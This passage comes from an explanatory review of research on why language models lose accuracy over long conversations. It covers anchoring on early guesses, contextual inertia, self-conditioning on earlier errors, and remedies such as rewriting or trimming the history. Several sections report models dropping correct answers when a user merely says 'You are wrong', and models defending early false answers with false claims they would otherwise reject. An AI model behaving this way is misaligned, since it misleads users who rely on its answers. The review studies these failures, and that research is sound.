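If early answers act as anchors, models should do worse in conversations where they answer early. Laban and colleagues tested this by sorting conversations by when the model first attempted an answer. They could do this only for programming and maths, because in the other tasks models nearly always attempted an answer at turn 1.

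| First attempt at an answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| First fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
| Second fifth | 40.5 |
| Third fifth | 51.7 |
| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 |

This correlation has at least two other possible explanations. Some questions may both tempt models to answer early and be harder to get right. The stopping rule may also contribute. A conversation ends when the model answers correctly, so a correct first attempt always comes on the last turn. If the researchers measured timing against the actual length of each conversation, correct first attempts would automatically fall in the last fifth.

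The length of the answers is better evidence that models build on what they have already written. In programming, database and summary tasks, the first attempt was about as long as an answer to the original question, and each further attempt was longer. The final answers on these tasks, and on table captioning, were 20% to 300% longer than the same models' answers when given all the information at once. The requirements were the same, so the extra material was probably left over from earlier attempts that the models had edited instead of replacing.

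In the snowball problem, a patch might keep the 3 hours and add time for the snowballs that melted in those 3 hours. Twenty-four would have melted, and replacing them at 20 an hour takes another 1.2 hours. The total of 4.2 hours takes the new fact into account but is still wrong, because more snowballs melt while Jay makes the replacements. (This error is invented, to show how an answer can change and remain too close to the old one.)

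### Were the early guesses reasonable?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the model is not at fault for the misunderstanding behind these results. Developers train chat models to be helpful, and people get annoyed by assistants that refuse to answer or keep asking questions. So when a request is incomplete, it makes sense for the model to guess what a typical user would want and answer provisionally.

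The simulated user then reveals the next detail without saying whether the guess was right. A person who received a wrong answer would often object, so the model may take the user's silence as approval. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's tangram players similarly accepted a description by letting the conversation continue. Laban and colleagues inspected the simulated conversations by hand and found that users' corrections of the model were relatively rare.

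Liu and colleagues put the argument in a formula. If I is a possible intention of the user and C_t is the conversation so far,

p(reply | C_t) = Σ_I p(reply | I) × p(I | C_t)

According to one account, a model's performance depends on how well it works out what the user is requesting and how well it carries out a request it has understood. Long conversations, on this account, damage only the model's ability to work out the request, and larger models cannot repair this because the user has left information out.

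This last step is the weakest. Some information is missing at turn 1 of a sharded task, but the user has supplied all of it by the final turn. The same models could use the same shards when they received them in one message. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a model in a sharded conversation usually has the facts.

Their remedy is a second model, called a mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the assistant to answer. Another model writes rules for the mediator by comparing failed conversations with successful single messages about the same tasks, using five examples per task. The assistant needs no further training.

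They tested this on four of the tasks, revealing the shards in a logical order to rule out a confusing order as the cause of the losses.

| Model | All at once | One shard per turn | Rewritten by the mediator | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

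The paper lists 92.7 as the first figure for GPT-5.2, but the model's four task scores average 91.1. The mediator recovered 20 to 24 points, but every model still scored 12 to 19 points lower than on the original questions. Forgetting is a poor explanation for the losses, because GPT-4o-mini's score rose only from 53.6 to 56.5 with the memory product mem0, and to 54.7 with a summary of the conversation.

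These gains fit the objection and anchoring equally well. A rewritten request clarifies what the user wants and can also leave out the model's earlier answers. Under one set of rules that the system generated, the mediator must take facts only from the user and ignore the AI's replies. The experiment made both changes at once, so it can't show which one helped.

A different test comes closer to separating them. Laban and Hayashi ended sharded conversations with a message that restated every shard, so the model had all the information. According to the later version of the paper, this message also told the model that its earlier solutions were wrong, so the user was no longer silent about the errors. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 90.9 it scored when it received the same shards in a single message with no prior conversation. GPT-4o-mini reached 66.5, compared with 84.4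 in the single-message condition.

The extra attempt makes this shortfall more striking. For a given question, let s be the chance that the model has already solved it before the final message, and c the chance that it solves the question from the bullet points alone. If the earlier conversation did no harm, the overall chance of success would be

s + (1 − s) × c

which is never less than c. GPT-4o should then have scored at least 90.9. Something in the earlier conversation evidently made the restated question harder to answer, though this test doesn't show whether it was the model's replies or simply the presence of other text.

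The objection is a sound defence of early guesses and a good reason not to apply the 39% figure to ordinary conversations, in which people can say that an answer is wrong. Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go even worse, because users misunderstand things, give up and sometimes never supply all the information. Neither side tested its prediction on real users. But the objection does not explain why models still do worse after the user has corrected them and restated everything. Lin and colleagues found a similar problem when a scripted user explicitly corrected the model's interpretation one turn later.

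### Contextual inertia

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, attribute the losses to contextual inertia, a model's tendency to keep to its previous line of reasoning when new information arrives. They studied sharded tasks as well as conversations in which the user begins with a complete problem containing wrong values, then explicitly corrects them one at a time. The model does not need to guess in this second kind of conversation.

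To score inertia, the researchers had GPT-4o compare a model's final answer with the reply just before it. GPT-4o judged how similar the two were in their logic and steps, and rated the similarity as weak (1), moderate (2) or strong (3). Most pairs were strongly similar. The researchers then divided the conversations into those that ended in a correct answer and those that ended in a wrong one. If I is the rating, they found

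p(I | correct ending) ≈ p(I | wrong ending)

They conclude that inertia is indiscriminate, meaning that models hold on to earlier reasoning to the same extent whether it helps or misleads them.

High similarity is not a fault in itself, because most steps of a correct solution stay the same when one fact in a maths problem changes. It is more important that similarity was no lower in conversations that ended in a wrong answer, where the model had more reason to depart from its earlier reply. This comparison is rough, because the researchers judged each conversation by its final answer and not by whether the earlier reply was sound. A three-point scale may also miss the one changed step that decides whether an answer is right.

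Chen and colleagues next asked GPT-4o to assign each wrong final answer to one of three causes: an error carried over from an earlier reply, an earlier reply that looked correct but misled the model later, or a new mistake in the last turn. Earlier replies accounted for 70% to 90% of the failures.

This is probably an overestimate for failures in general. The researchers included only problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time when given all the information at once. That sensibly excludes problems that are too hard, but it also removes many cases in which the model would have made a new mistake anyway. In sharded tasks, early answers lack facts by design, so a judge looking for a flawed earlier reply will nearly always find one, whether or not that flaw caused the later error.

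### Training against single-turn answers

The training remedy uses as its standard the answers the model itself gives when it is given the complete question. The researchers call these answers "single-turn anchors", so in their method an anchor is something the model should stay close to.

They first collect conversations in which the model does worse than it would with all the information in one message. The model then writes several final replies to each conversation, and each reply earns a reward:

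R = R_v + α × R_s

R_v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. R_s measures how likely the original model would have been to write the reply if it had read all the facts in a single message, averaged over tokens so that long replies are not penalized. The weight α is small enough that a correct reply still scores above average. Training makes replies with higher rewards more likely. A reply that follows an outdated plan gets a low R_s because the model would rarely have written it without the earlier conversation.

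The researchers trained four small models on maths conversations only, and then tested them on programming as well.

| Model | Maths, facts added | Maths, facts corrected | Programming, facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.3% → 71.5% | 60.3% → 74.5% | 22.0% → 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.8% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 82.2% | 31.2% → 35.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.2% → 90.3% | 81.4% → 89.8% | 37.0% → 55.2% |
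| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.0% → 64.9% | 58.5% → 64.0% | 14.0% → 20.5% |

After training, final answers stayed similar to the preceding replies in conversations where the original model had succeeded, but became less similar where it had failed. The models had evidently learned to keep earlier material more selectively. On maths problems with added facts, Qwen2.5-7B now did as well as it did with a single message.

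Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers to the same kind of conversation, achieved about 70% of the total gain, averaged over the four models. The single-turn standard added between 2 and 5 points. Its main advantage may be that it also works alone, which would be useful for questions that have no answer key. In one test, training with the standard but without any check of the answers did about as well as the full method.

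Another limit is that the largest model the researchers trained had 8 billion weights, probably far fewer than leading chat assistants have. Its score on single-message maths problems fell from 78.2% to 75.4%, while its score in conversations rose from 44.3% to 65.4%. The method also relies on the model being able to solve the problem once it has all the facts. Nobody knows yet whether it would help with a question such as why a shop's orders fell, where even all the facts may leave the answer uncertain.

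### Dropping a correct answer

Models can also change their answers too easily. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) asked models multiple-choice questions, then sent the same short follow-up nine times, with no new facts. The table shows accuracy on maths questions at the first turn and at the later turn where it was lowest.

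| Follow-up | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|
| "Think again" | 40.7% → 30.1% | 30.3% → 24.6% |
| "Are you sure?" | 41.4% → 36.4% | 31.6% → 26.8% |
| "You are wrong" | 41.0% → 29.1% | 31.5% → 19.1% |

Choosing the worst turn somewhat exaggerates the fall in accuracy. But when the researchers repeated 500 of the questions to Gemini nine times without any follow-up, accuracy changed by no more than 2.8 points. The pressure in the follow-up therefore seems to matter more than the repetition.

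The effect varied widely among stronger models. In a smaller test, He and colleagues combined each follow-up with a rewording of the question. The follow-up "You are wrong" reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on maths questions from 80.4% to 50.0%, but reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on general-knowledge questions only from 89.5% to 84.1%. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025.

Some of these changes may be guesses and not deference to the user. Let f be the chance that a correct answer becomes wrong at the next turn, and g the chance that a wrong one becomes correct. If these chances stay constant, accuracy moves towards

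g / (f + g)

regardless of where it started. With f = 15% and g = 5%, it moves towards 25%. A model that starts at 41% gets worse, while one that starts at 10% gets better. He and colleagues saw both directions. On a set of very hard questions, GPT-4.1-nano began at about 10% and gained roughly 2 points under all three follow-ups, perhaps because it was switching between guesses.

For the maths questions, the formula predicts that Gemini's long-run accuracy will be about 12 points below its starting level, averaged over the three follow-ups. This is an extrapolation, and few people would ask "Are you sure?" indefinitely, so the losses in the first nine follow-ups are more relevant to actual use.

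### How one model can do both

GPT-4o was tested in both lines of research. It lost 42% of its score on sharded tasks, where it had to revise early answers, and it gave up some correct answers when the user told it, without giving a reason, that it was wrong. The content of the user's messages can explain both results, while a general stubbornness or a general willingness to change can't.

| | The user does not challenge the answer | The user challenges the answer |
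|---|---|---|
| No new facts | Accuracy barely changes when the question is repeated (He and colleagues) | Models drop some correct answers (He and colleagues) |
| New facts | Models keep too much of their earlier answers (Laban and colleagues) | Models recover part of the loss (Laban and Hayashi) |

In a sharded task, the user may add a detail that makes the old answer wrong without pointing out the conflict. In other cases, the user says "You are wrong" without giving a reason. A model that responds more to signs of approval or disapproval than to the facts would err in both situations.

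A small calculation shows how this could work. Let e be the odds that the old answer is correct according to the facts. Suppose that having the answer in the conversation history multiplies the odds that the model gives it again by h, and that a challenge from the user divides them by d:

odds of repeating the answer = e × h / d

A model that weighed only the facts would have h = 1, and its d would exceed 1 only to the extent that the user was likely to know better. Suppose instead that a model has h = 4 and d = 20. In one conversation, a new fact lowers the odds that the old answer is right to 1 to 3 (a 25% chance), and the user says nothing about it. The odds that the model repeats the old answer are 1/3 × 4 = 1.33, so it does so 57% of the time. In another conversation, the odds that the old answer is right are 3 to 1 (a 75% chance), but the user writes "You are wrong." The odds that the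 model repeats the answer are then 3 × 4 / 20 = 0.6, so it does so only 38% of the time.

Kawada and Kellis found that models give too little weight to their initial preferences when a message proposes another answer, which is consistent with a large d. But the studies of sharded tasks and repeated questioning used different problems, so we can't use them to estimate h and d for any real model. A researcher could estimate both values by giving one model the same problems in all four situations in the table.

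The two errors may also affect different parts of an answer. Chen and colleagues compared a model's reasoning steps, whereas He and colleagues recorded which option a model chose. A model could switch options while keeping the mistaken assumption behind its first choice. If the shop owner asked "Are you sure?", for example, the model might recommend shorter emails instead of fewer, but still assume that emails caused the fall in orders.

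## How errors and assumptions compound over many turns

By turn 8 of the shop conversation, the lighter mailing schedule makes sense only if the fall in orders is more than a seasonal dip, customers notice how often the emails arrive, the emails have tired them, this is why they stopped ordering, and fewer emails will bring them back. Because all five assumptions must be true, the plan can be much less likely to be right than any one of them. Two other problems compound in different ways. The owner and the model may also count the same evidence more than once, and an error in the history can make the next one more likely.

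### Several assumptions at once

Suppose that each of the five assumptions is true with probability 0.8, and that they are independent, so that learning about one tells the owner nothing about the others. The probability that all five are true is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

Each assumption looks fairly safe, but there is a two-thirds chance that at least one is false, even if the model reasons perfectly. It would be a mistake to treat the whole plan as 80% likely to be right because its latest step is.

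Real assumptions are rarely independent. If five assumptions are each 80% likely to be true, the probability that all five are true can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, depending on how they are related. It is 0.8 if they are always either all true or all false. It is 0 if no two are ever false at the same time, because their 20% chances of being false then add up to 100%, so one of them is always false.

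The same multiplication applies to the steps of a task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use it to estimate how long a task a model can complete. If the model gets each step right with probability p and a single error spoils the result, its chance of success falls to s after

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a perfect result falls to 50% after 69 steps. At 99.9%, this takes 693 steps. The formula assumes that the model never corrects an error and that p stays the same throughout.

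### Repetition mistaken for evidence

Suppose the email explanation starts at even odds, and the owner then finds a rise in unsubscribes that is three times as probable if the explanation is true. The odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. The model concludes that the emails are probably to blame and restates this in two later replies. If the owner treats each restatement as new evidence of the same strength, the odds become

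1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

which is 27 to 1, or 96%. Only one of those threes is legitimate. The model would probably have restated its conclusion whether or not it was true, so a restatement should multiply the odds by 1.

Few people would knowingly give a repetition that much weight, but smaller weights also compound. If each restatement multiplies the odds by only 1.2, ten restatements raise them from 3 to 1 to about 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. Each new assumption the plan needs also lowers the probability that the whole plan is right, so the owner can become more confident while the plan becomes less likely to work.

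### A rising error rate

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes self-conditioning, the effect of a model's own earlier errors on its later error rate, with a simple formula. Let q be the chance of an error when the history is free of errors, and suppose that each earlier error adds c to that chance. The expected error rate at turn t is then

q_t = q + c × (q_1 + ... + q_(t−1)) = q × (1 + c)^(t−1)

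For example, suppose the initial error rate q is 2% and each error adds 5 percentage points. The error rate reaches 5% at turn 20 and 22% at turn 50. Over 50 turns, the model makes about 4.2 errors on average, compared with 1 if the rate had stayed at 2%.

Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, adds errors only to conversations that already contain one. If the model has a 2% chance of making its first error on each turn, the chance of 50 turns without an error is 0.98^50, or 36%, with or without self-conditioning.

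The formula is a rough illustration that nobody has fitted to data, and it becomes inaccurate as the predicted rate approaches 100%. Harder questions or a longer input can also raise the error rate, so a test of self-conditioning has to change only the errors in the history.

### Defending an early false answer

The best-known early evidence concerns errors within a single reply. Asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 answered that it was not and gave 13 × 745 as proof. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. In a new conversation, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9677. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) calls this pattern hallucination snowballing, in which a model supports an early false answer with further false claims that it would otherwise reject.

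Zhang and colleagues wrote 500 yes/no questions on each of three subjects: prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. GPT-4 answered 17% correctly and ChatGPT 40%. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", before any working, and then justified that answer. When asked separately about the false claims in these justifications, GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT 67%, so the models evidently had the knowledge to avoid most of them. But in the published examples the correct reply to the separate question is always "no", so a bias towards "no" may have raised these percentages.

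Asking the models to think step by step prevented most of the wrong answers, including all of those about senators. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining failures contained a snowballed claim.

Later work supports the pattern more than the explanation. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, took 111 wrong answers from three models, replaced the first wrong fact in each with the correct one, and had the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, so the improvement may have come from interrupting the original answer rather than from correcting it. The questions were also about obscure facts, and the models gave the correct fact in only 2 of the 111 cases when asked separately, so they were not justifying answers they could have recognised as false.

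*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found a related pattern in a small reasoning model working on contest maths problems. Its errors often came early and spread through steps that each followed sensibly from the one before. Sometimes the model could still reach the right answer when it tried again from the same point.

### Keeping a running total

To study self-conditioning over many turns, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. The model receives a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user gives one or more of the words, and the model must look up their numbers and add them to a running total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the total after both is 57. If the next turn gives "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the total becomes −39.

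The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights, giving them one word per turn and not letting them write out their reasoning. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of the conversations. The models were also nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, which suggests that they struggled to combine these steps while keeping track of the total.

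A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce the same result after 15 turns, so that result alone does not show that earlier errors cause later ones. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the total changed by the right amount, even when the previous total was wrong. This per-turn accuracy still declined over the conversation.

The researchers then separated the effects of length and earlier errors by replacing the model's replies with artificial ones in the same format. They made all the earlier totals correct in some histories and a chosen share wrong in others. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which they attribute to length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they planted more errors, and length can't explain this further drop because the histories were equally long.

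Larger models stayed much more accurate as conversations grew longer. Models with more than 200 billion weights, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But their accuracy also fell as the researchers planted more errors, so greater size did not remove self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models continue the pattern when their history is full of wrong totals, and that larger models may follow such patterns more closely.

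Planting errors gives the researchers good control, but some of these histories are unlike anything a capable model would produce. Dozens of wrong totals give a model good evidence that the conversation doesn't follow the stated rules. One or two natural errors may have a much smaller effect.

To see whether the problem occurs in more realistic work, the researchers read others' notes on failed agent runs. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. In some of these runs, the agent kept trying an action that had already failed. These are rough estimates, because the researchers classified the failures by hand and did not alter the agents' histories.

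Sinha and colleagues also found that Gemma3-12B sustained the task for longer when they kept only the most recent turns in the input, and that keeping fewer turns worked better. Dropping old turns suits a running total because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past, but a discussion may depend on something said much earlier.

### Reasoning before the answer

In "thinking" mode, Qwen3 models write out reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy in this mode did not fall when the researchers planted errors, even at turn 100 with every earlier total wrong. Training may have optimized these models more for correct results than for likely continuations. The software also removed the reasoning of earlier turns from the input, which may have reduced the influence of the history.

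The researchers read some of the reasoning and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier totals. This is hard to reconcile with the scoring, because a model that recounted all the words after a wrong total would change the total by the "wrong" amount and should have lost marks. Either the models did use the latest total or the scoring in this test accepted the true one.

Gemma3 models told to think step by step still made more errors when the history contained more errors. Their earlier reasoning had to stay in the input because they stopped reasoning without it, so this test does not separate the effect of special training from the effect of a cleaner history. Asking models to recheck the whole total at every turn helped Gemma3 at first but filled its context window sooner, and it made almost no difference to the Qwen3 thinking models.

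Reasoning models are also easier to mislead on harder problems. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 of them maths, science, programming and puzzle questions along with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. The table shows how one wrong solution affected accuracy on 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American maths contest.

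| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% |

The leading models lost little, and on another contest GPT-5 scored a point higher with the wrong solution than without it. Cheng and colleagues also chose problems that strong models solved only some of the time, which leaves the most room for a wrong solution to do harm.

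Labelling the solution as wrong did not restore accuracy on most of the tests. In a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, the models wrote calculations closer in structure to the wrong solution after seeing it than they did without seeing it. So a model can reject an answer and still reuse the approach behind it.

The two studies gave the models different kinds of error. One used wrong totals, which are bare numbers that a model can ignore if it still has the words and their values. The other used wrong solutions, which contain arguments that the model was instructed to study. Most replies in a long discussion are more like these solutions than the totals, so reasoning models may avoid self-conditioning in bookkeeping but remain partly susceptible to it in discussion.

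### An error that persists without spreading

One wrong number can make every later answer wrong, even if the model makes new mistakes no more often than before. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small model, in non-thinking mode. The model processed a list of 400 records, one per message. For each record, it had to write the number of records so far, copy a code, add two numbers and point out any code it had seen before.

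In 20 runs the model never miscounted the records. Serval then changed one of the model's own replies so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it during the test. It could have recounted the records, but it kept adding 1 to the latest figure, which was a natural way to follow the instruction to keep a count.

This confirms that a wrong value in the history can persist, but it is not self-conditioning, because the model went on adding 1 correctly after the planted error. Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, almost every later step would count as right, but a user who needed the number of records would get a wrong answer every time.

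Serval also found errors that earlier errors cannot explain, which is a reason not to attribute every late decline to self-conditioning. The model became worse at recognising repeated codes after step 200. To check whether mistakes in the history caused this, Serval counted only the steps before a run's first error of any kind. The error rate still rose, from about 0.1% to 1.3% on one computer and from 0.1% to 1.2% on another. Each of the higher rates is based on only five errors, and some of the repeats were harder because they came up to 300 steps after the original.

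An exact reminder of the count before each new message corrected the planted error within two steps in all 20 runs. In a further test, Serval inserted irrelevant text before every message. The model miscounted in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder and in none with it. Neutral text of the same length as the reminder did not help. A single reminder just after the first miscount was less reliable. In five of 15 runs the model never recovered, and in another five it recovered but later went wrong again. The experimenter's software supplied the correct count each time, which an ordinary user could do only by keeping a separate record.

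### One hundred turns of record-keeping

Şenol tested a similar remedy on more complicated records, using 100-turn conversations about warehouse stock (like the earlier example of the 40 crates), budgets, laboratory containers and project schedules. A conventional program calculated the correct answer at every turn.

Three models each held 30 of these conversations under two conditions. In one, the input contained the full conversation history. In the other, it contained only the newest message and an exact summary of the current records, which the program had calculated. Şenol first measured each model's accuracy on single questions at 12 difficulty levels and used the results to set the level throughout the conversations, so that later questions would not be inherently harder than earlier ones. The table gives the share of correct answers.

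| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Turns 6–20 | Turns 21–100 | Exact summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10% within twenty turns. Over all 100 turns, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher with the exact summary than with the full history. Some conversations were set to become harder over time, but accuracy also collapsed in those that stayed easy. After turn 20, accuracy in the easy conversations was 10% to 14% with the full history and 82% to 86% with the summary.

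Self-conditioning isn't needed to explain a fall this steep. Suppose a model has a constant 9% chance at each turn of losing track of the records and never recovers. After 20 turns, its accuracy will have fallen from 60% to

0.6 × 0.91^20 = 0.09

or about 9%. The model would be making new errors at the same rate throughout, but old ones would persist, as Serval's planted count did. This calculation shows only that persistence could be enough. The exact summary also shortened the input from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred by turn 100 and removed the model's earlier replies, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from length, from the number of changes to track or from accumulated errors.

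Şenol also asked whether anyone could notice the collapse without knowing the right answers. For GPT-4o-mini, the software sampled three replies at every turn and scored them on coherence (the absence of contradictions between neighbouring steps of the reasoning), consistency (how often the three answers agreed), and stability (how similar the replies' wording was).

| Measure, from 0 to 1 | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
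|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Accuracy fell almost to zero while the replies became more alike. A model that starts from a wrong record can reason coherently from it and reach the same wrong result each time. Someone who regenerates a reply twice and gets the same answer both times may therefore be counting one error as three pieces of evidence.

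None of the automatic monitors that Şenol tried gave a reliable early warning across models, partly because drops in accuracy are hard to detect from a small sample. If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly, even someone who knows the right answers and checks its last 20 replies has an 80% chance of noticing a drop only if it is at least 24 percentage points, given a 5% risk of a false alarm. In simulations with the actual monitors, one conversation was enough to detect only drops of about 50 points. Pooling six conversations lowered this threshold to 20 points.

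### The same effect on short tasks

In a separate experiment, Şenol used 48 maths problems in the form of sharded tasks, in which the user reveals a problem piece by piece. They took between four and nine turns. One version of the input contained the whole conversation, and the other contained all the user's messages but none of the model's replies. These are the shares of problems that each model had solved by the last turn:

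| Model | With its own replies | Without them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.8% | 89.6% | 20.8 points |
| Mistral-7B | 6.3% | 35.4% | 29.2 points |
| Llama-4 Scout | 85.4% | 95.8% | 10.4 points |

The difference for Llama-4 Scout could be chance. In 34 cases across the three models, only the version without replies led to a correct answer, and in 5 cases only the full conversation did.

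Mistral-7B often failed by answering that it needed more information when it already had everything it needed. This answer had been correct earlier in the task, and with those earlier replies in its input, the model tended to repeat it at the last turn. Cautious early replies can evidently persist, as wrong ones can.

This experiment gives better evidence than the 100-turn experiment about the effect of the model's own replies, because both of its versions contained the same user messages. But the version without replies was also shorter, which may account for part of the difference.

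Both experiments come from one author, who reached all the models through a single academic service. Şenol fixed the main comparisons in advance, which guards against choosing favourable results, but for the long conversations Şenol did so only after collecting almost half the data and seeing some results for GPT-4o-mini. The models are small or old by current standards. Şenol left out a newer one, Gemma 4 31B, because even the hardest questions were too easy for its calibration. Current leading models might show a much smaller or later decline. The gain from the summary is also a best case, because the program that wrote it never made a mistake, while a model writing its own summary can leave out a hedge or add a false entry.

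### Discussions without an answer key

Errors could be either less or more harmful in the shop conversation than in these tasks. One wrong entry in a running total makes every later total wrong. In a discussion, the owner can ask a question that doesn't depend on the earlier mistake, or mention a fact that contradicts it. But a wrong explanation of customers' behaviour is harder to check than a wrong total, and can look right for months. The percentages from record-keeping therefore can't serve as estimates for discussions.

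Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had models write long factual answers in prose and checked the individual claims. In a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported when the previous claim was unsupported as when it was supported. In a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, it was 1.71 times as likely.

Chakrabarti concludes that errors compound faster in larger models, but the underlying rates are less alarming. After a supported claim, the chance of an unsupported one was 74% for the smallest model and 29% for the larger one. Multiplying each rate by that model's relative increase gives about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim. The larger model was more reliable in both cases, but its error rate rose more after a first error.

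The errors may also have clustered because of the subject matter. Chakrabarti found the same pattern in answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which rules out the explanation that some topics were hard throughout. But an answer can move from a person's well-documented career to their obscure childhood, and several errors in a row may then reflect missing knowledge. The study also measured errors within one reply, so it doesn't show what happens after the user responds.

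Even without such an experiment, the arithmetic of several assumptions and repeated evidence applies to a discussion, though nobody can give exact probabilities for the owner's five assumptions. Şenol's remedy is harder to transfer, because a program can calculate how many crates are in a warehouse but not why customers stopped ordering. The owner could keep a verified record of unsubscribes, orders and delivery times, and add "email fatigue" only after someone had tested that explanation.

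## What changes when the model's earlier replies are removed

A researcher could test whether the model's own replies narrowed the shop conversation by deleting them, keeping everything the owner wrote, and having the model answer the message about delivery times again. If the model now names late deliveries as a possible cause but didn't before, its earlier replies probably kept it from doing so.

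### What the test can establish

Most other evidence about a model's own words leaves room for a rival explanation. Laban and colleagues found that early attempts at an answer go with poor final scores, but a hard question could cause both. When GPT-4o read failed conversations for Chen and colleagues and blamed earlier replies, it was estimating what would have happened without them. Removing the replies shows what does happen. If U stands for the user's messages, A for the model's earlier replies, A0 for whatever takes their place and S for the score of the final reply, then

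effect = E[S | U, A0] − E[S | U, A]

where E is the average over many attempts. U is the same on both sides, so the difficulty of the question, the order of the facts and the user's opinions can't explain a difference. A positive effect means that the original replies did more harm than good.

Deleting replies shortens the input, so a careful experiment needs a version that replaces them with filler of the same length. Deletion can also remove something the user is talking about. If a user writes "The second one is not working" and the reply containing the list is gone, the model will fail for lack of information.

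A bigger limitation is that the user's messages depend on the model's replies. If the model had asked about deliveries at turn 3, the owner would have written something else at turn 4 and might never have coined "email fatigue". Deleting the model's replies at turn 20 leaves that phrase in the owner's messages. The test therefore measures the replies' direct effect on the final answer, but not their effect through what the user wrote.

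### Real conversations with less history

Huang and colleagues tested several reduced histories on 300 real conversations, half from each of two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM. Each conversation had 5 to 10 exchanges and at least one technical keyword, such as "code" or "equation". Four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, replied to each user message after the first, with the full history and with each reduced one. GPT-5 then compared the replies on quality and staying on topic. The table shows the number of models for which each reduced history did about as well as the full one, or better.

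| What the model received besides the current message | Quality | Keeping to the topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the last exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User's messages only | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The criterion for this count is loose enough to include small losses. A reduced history qualified if the confidence intervals of the two win rates were no more than 10 percentage points apart.

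Summaries worked best, often better than the full history. Summaries and the last exchange each needed only about an eighth as much text as the full history, and they also made new replies about 25% shorter. In one conversation, the model's 36,000-character first reply included a function for splitting a table of texts, and the user later asked for a different function to split a single text. The model largely rebuilt the old function when it had the full history, but wrote the new one when it had a one-sentence summary.

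Keeping only the user's messages caused a modest loss of quality. Of these messages, 36.4% needed no history. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback on an earlier reply, such as "Use Python instead of Java for the code example", which a model can often act on without seeing that reply. The other 33.1% referred back without concrete feedback. In both groups of follow-ups, replies written without the earlier ones still won about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2.

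*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* used earlier replies from the original chat assistants in its main experiment, not the four models' own. When Huang and colleagues used each model's own replies instead, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did better without them, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still wrote better replies with them. This version is also flawed, because the users were responding to the original assistant. Their follow-ups may not fit what the tested model had written, which makes its replies less useful than they would be in a real chat.

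### Can the judge be trusted?

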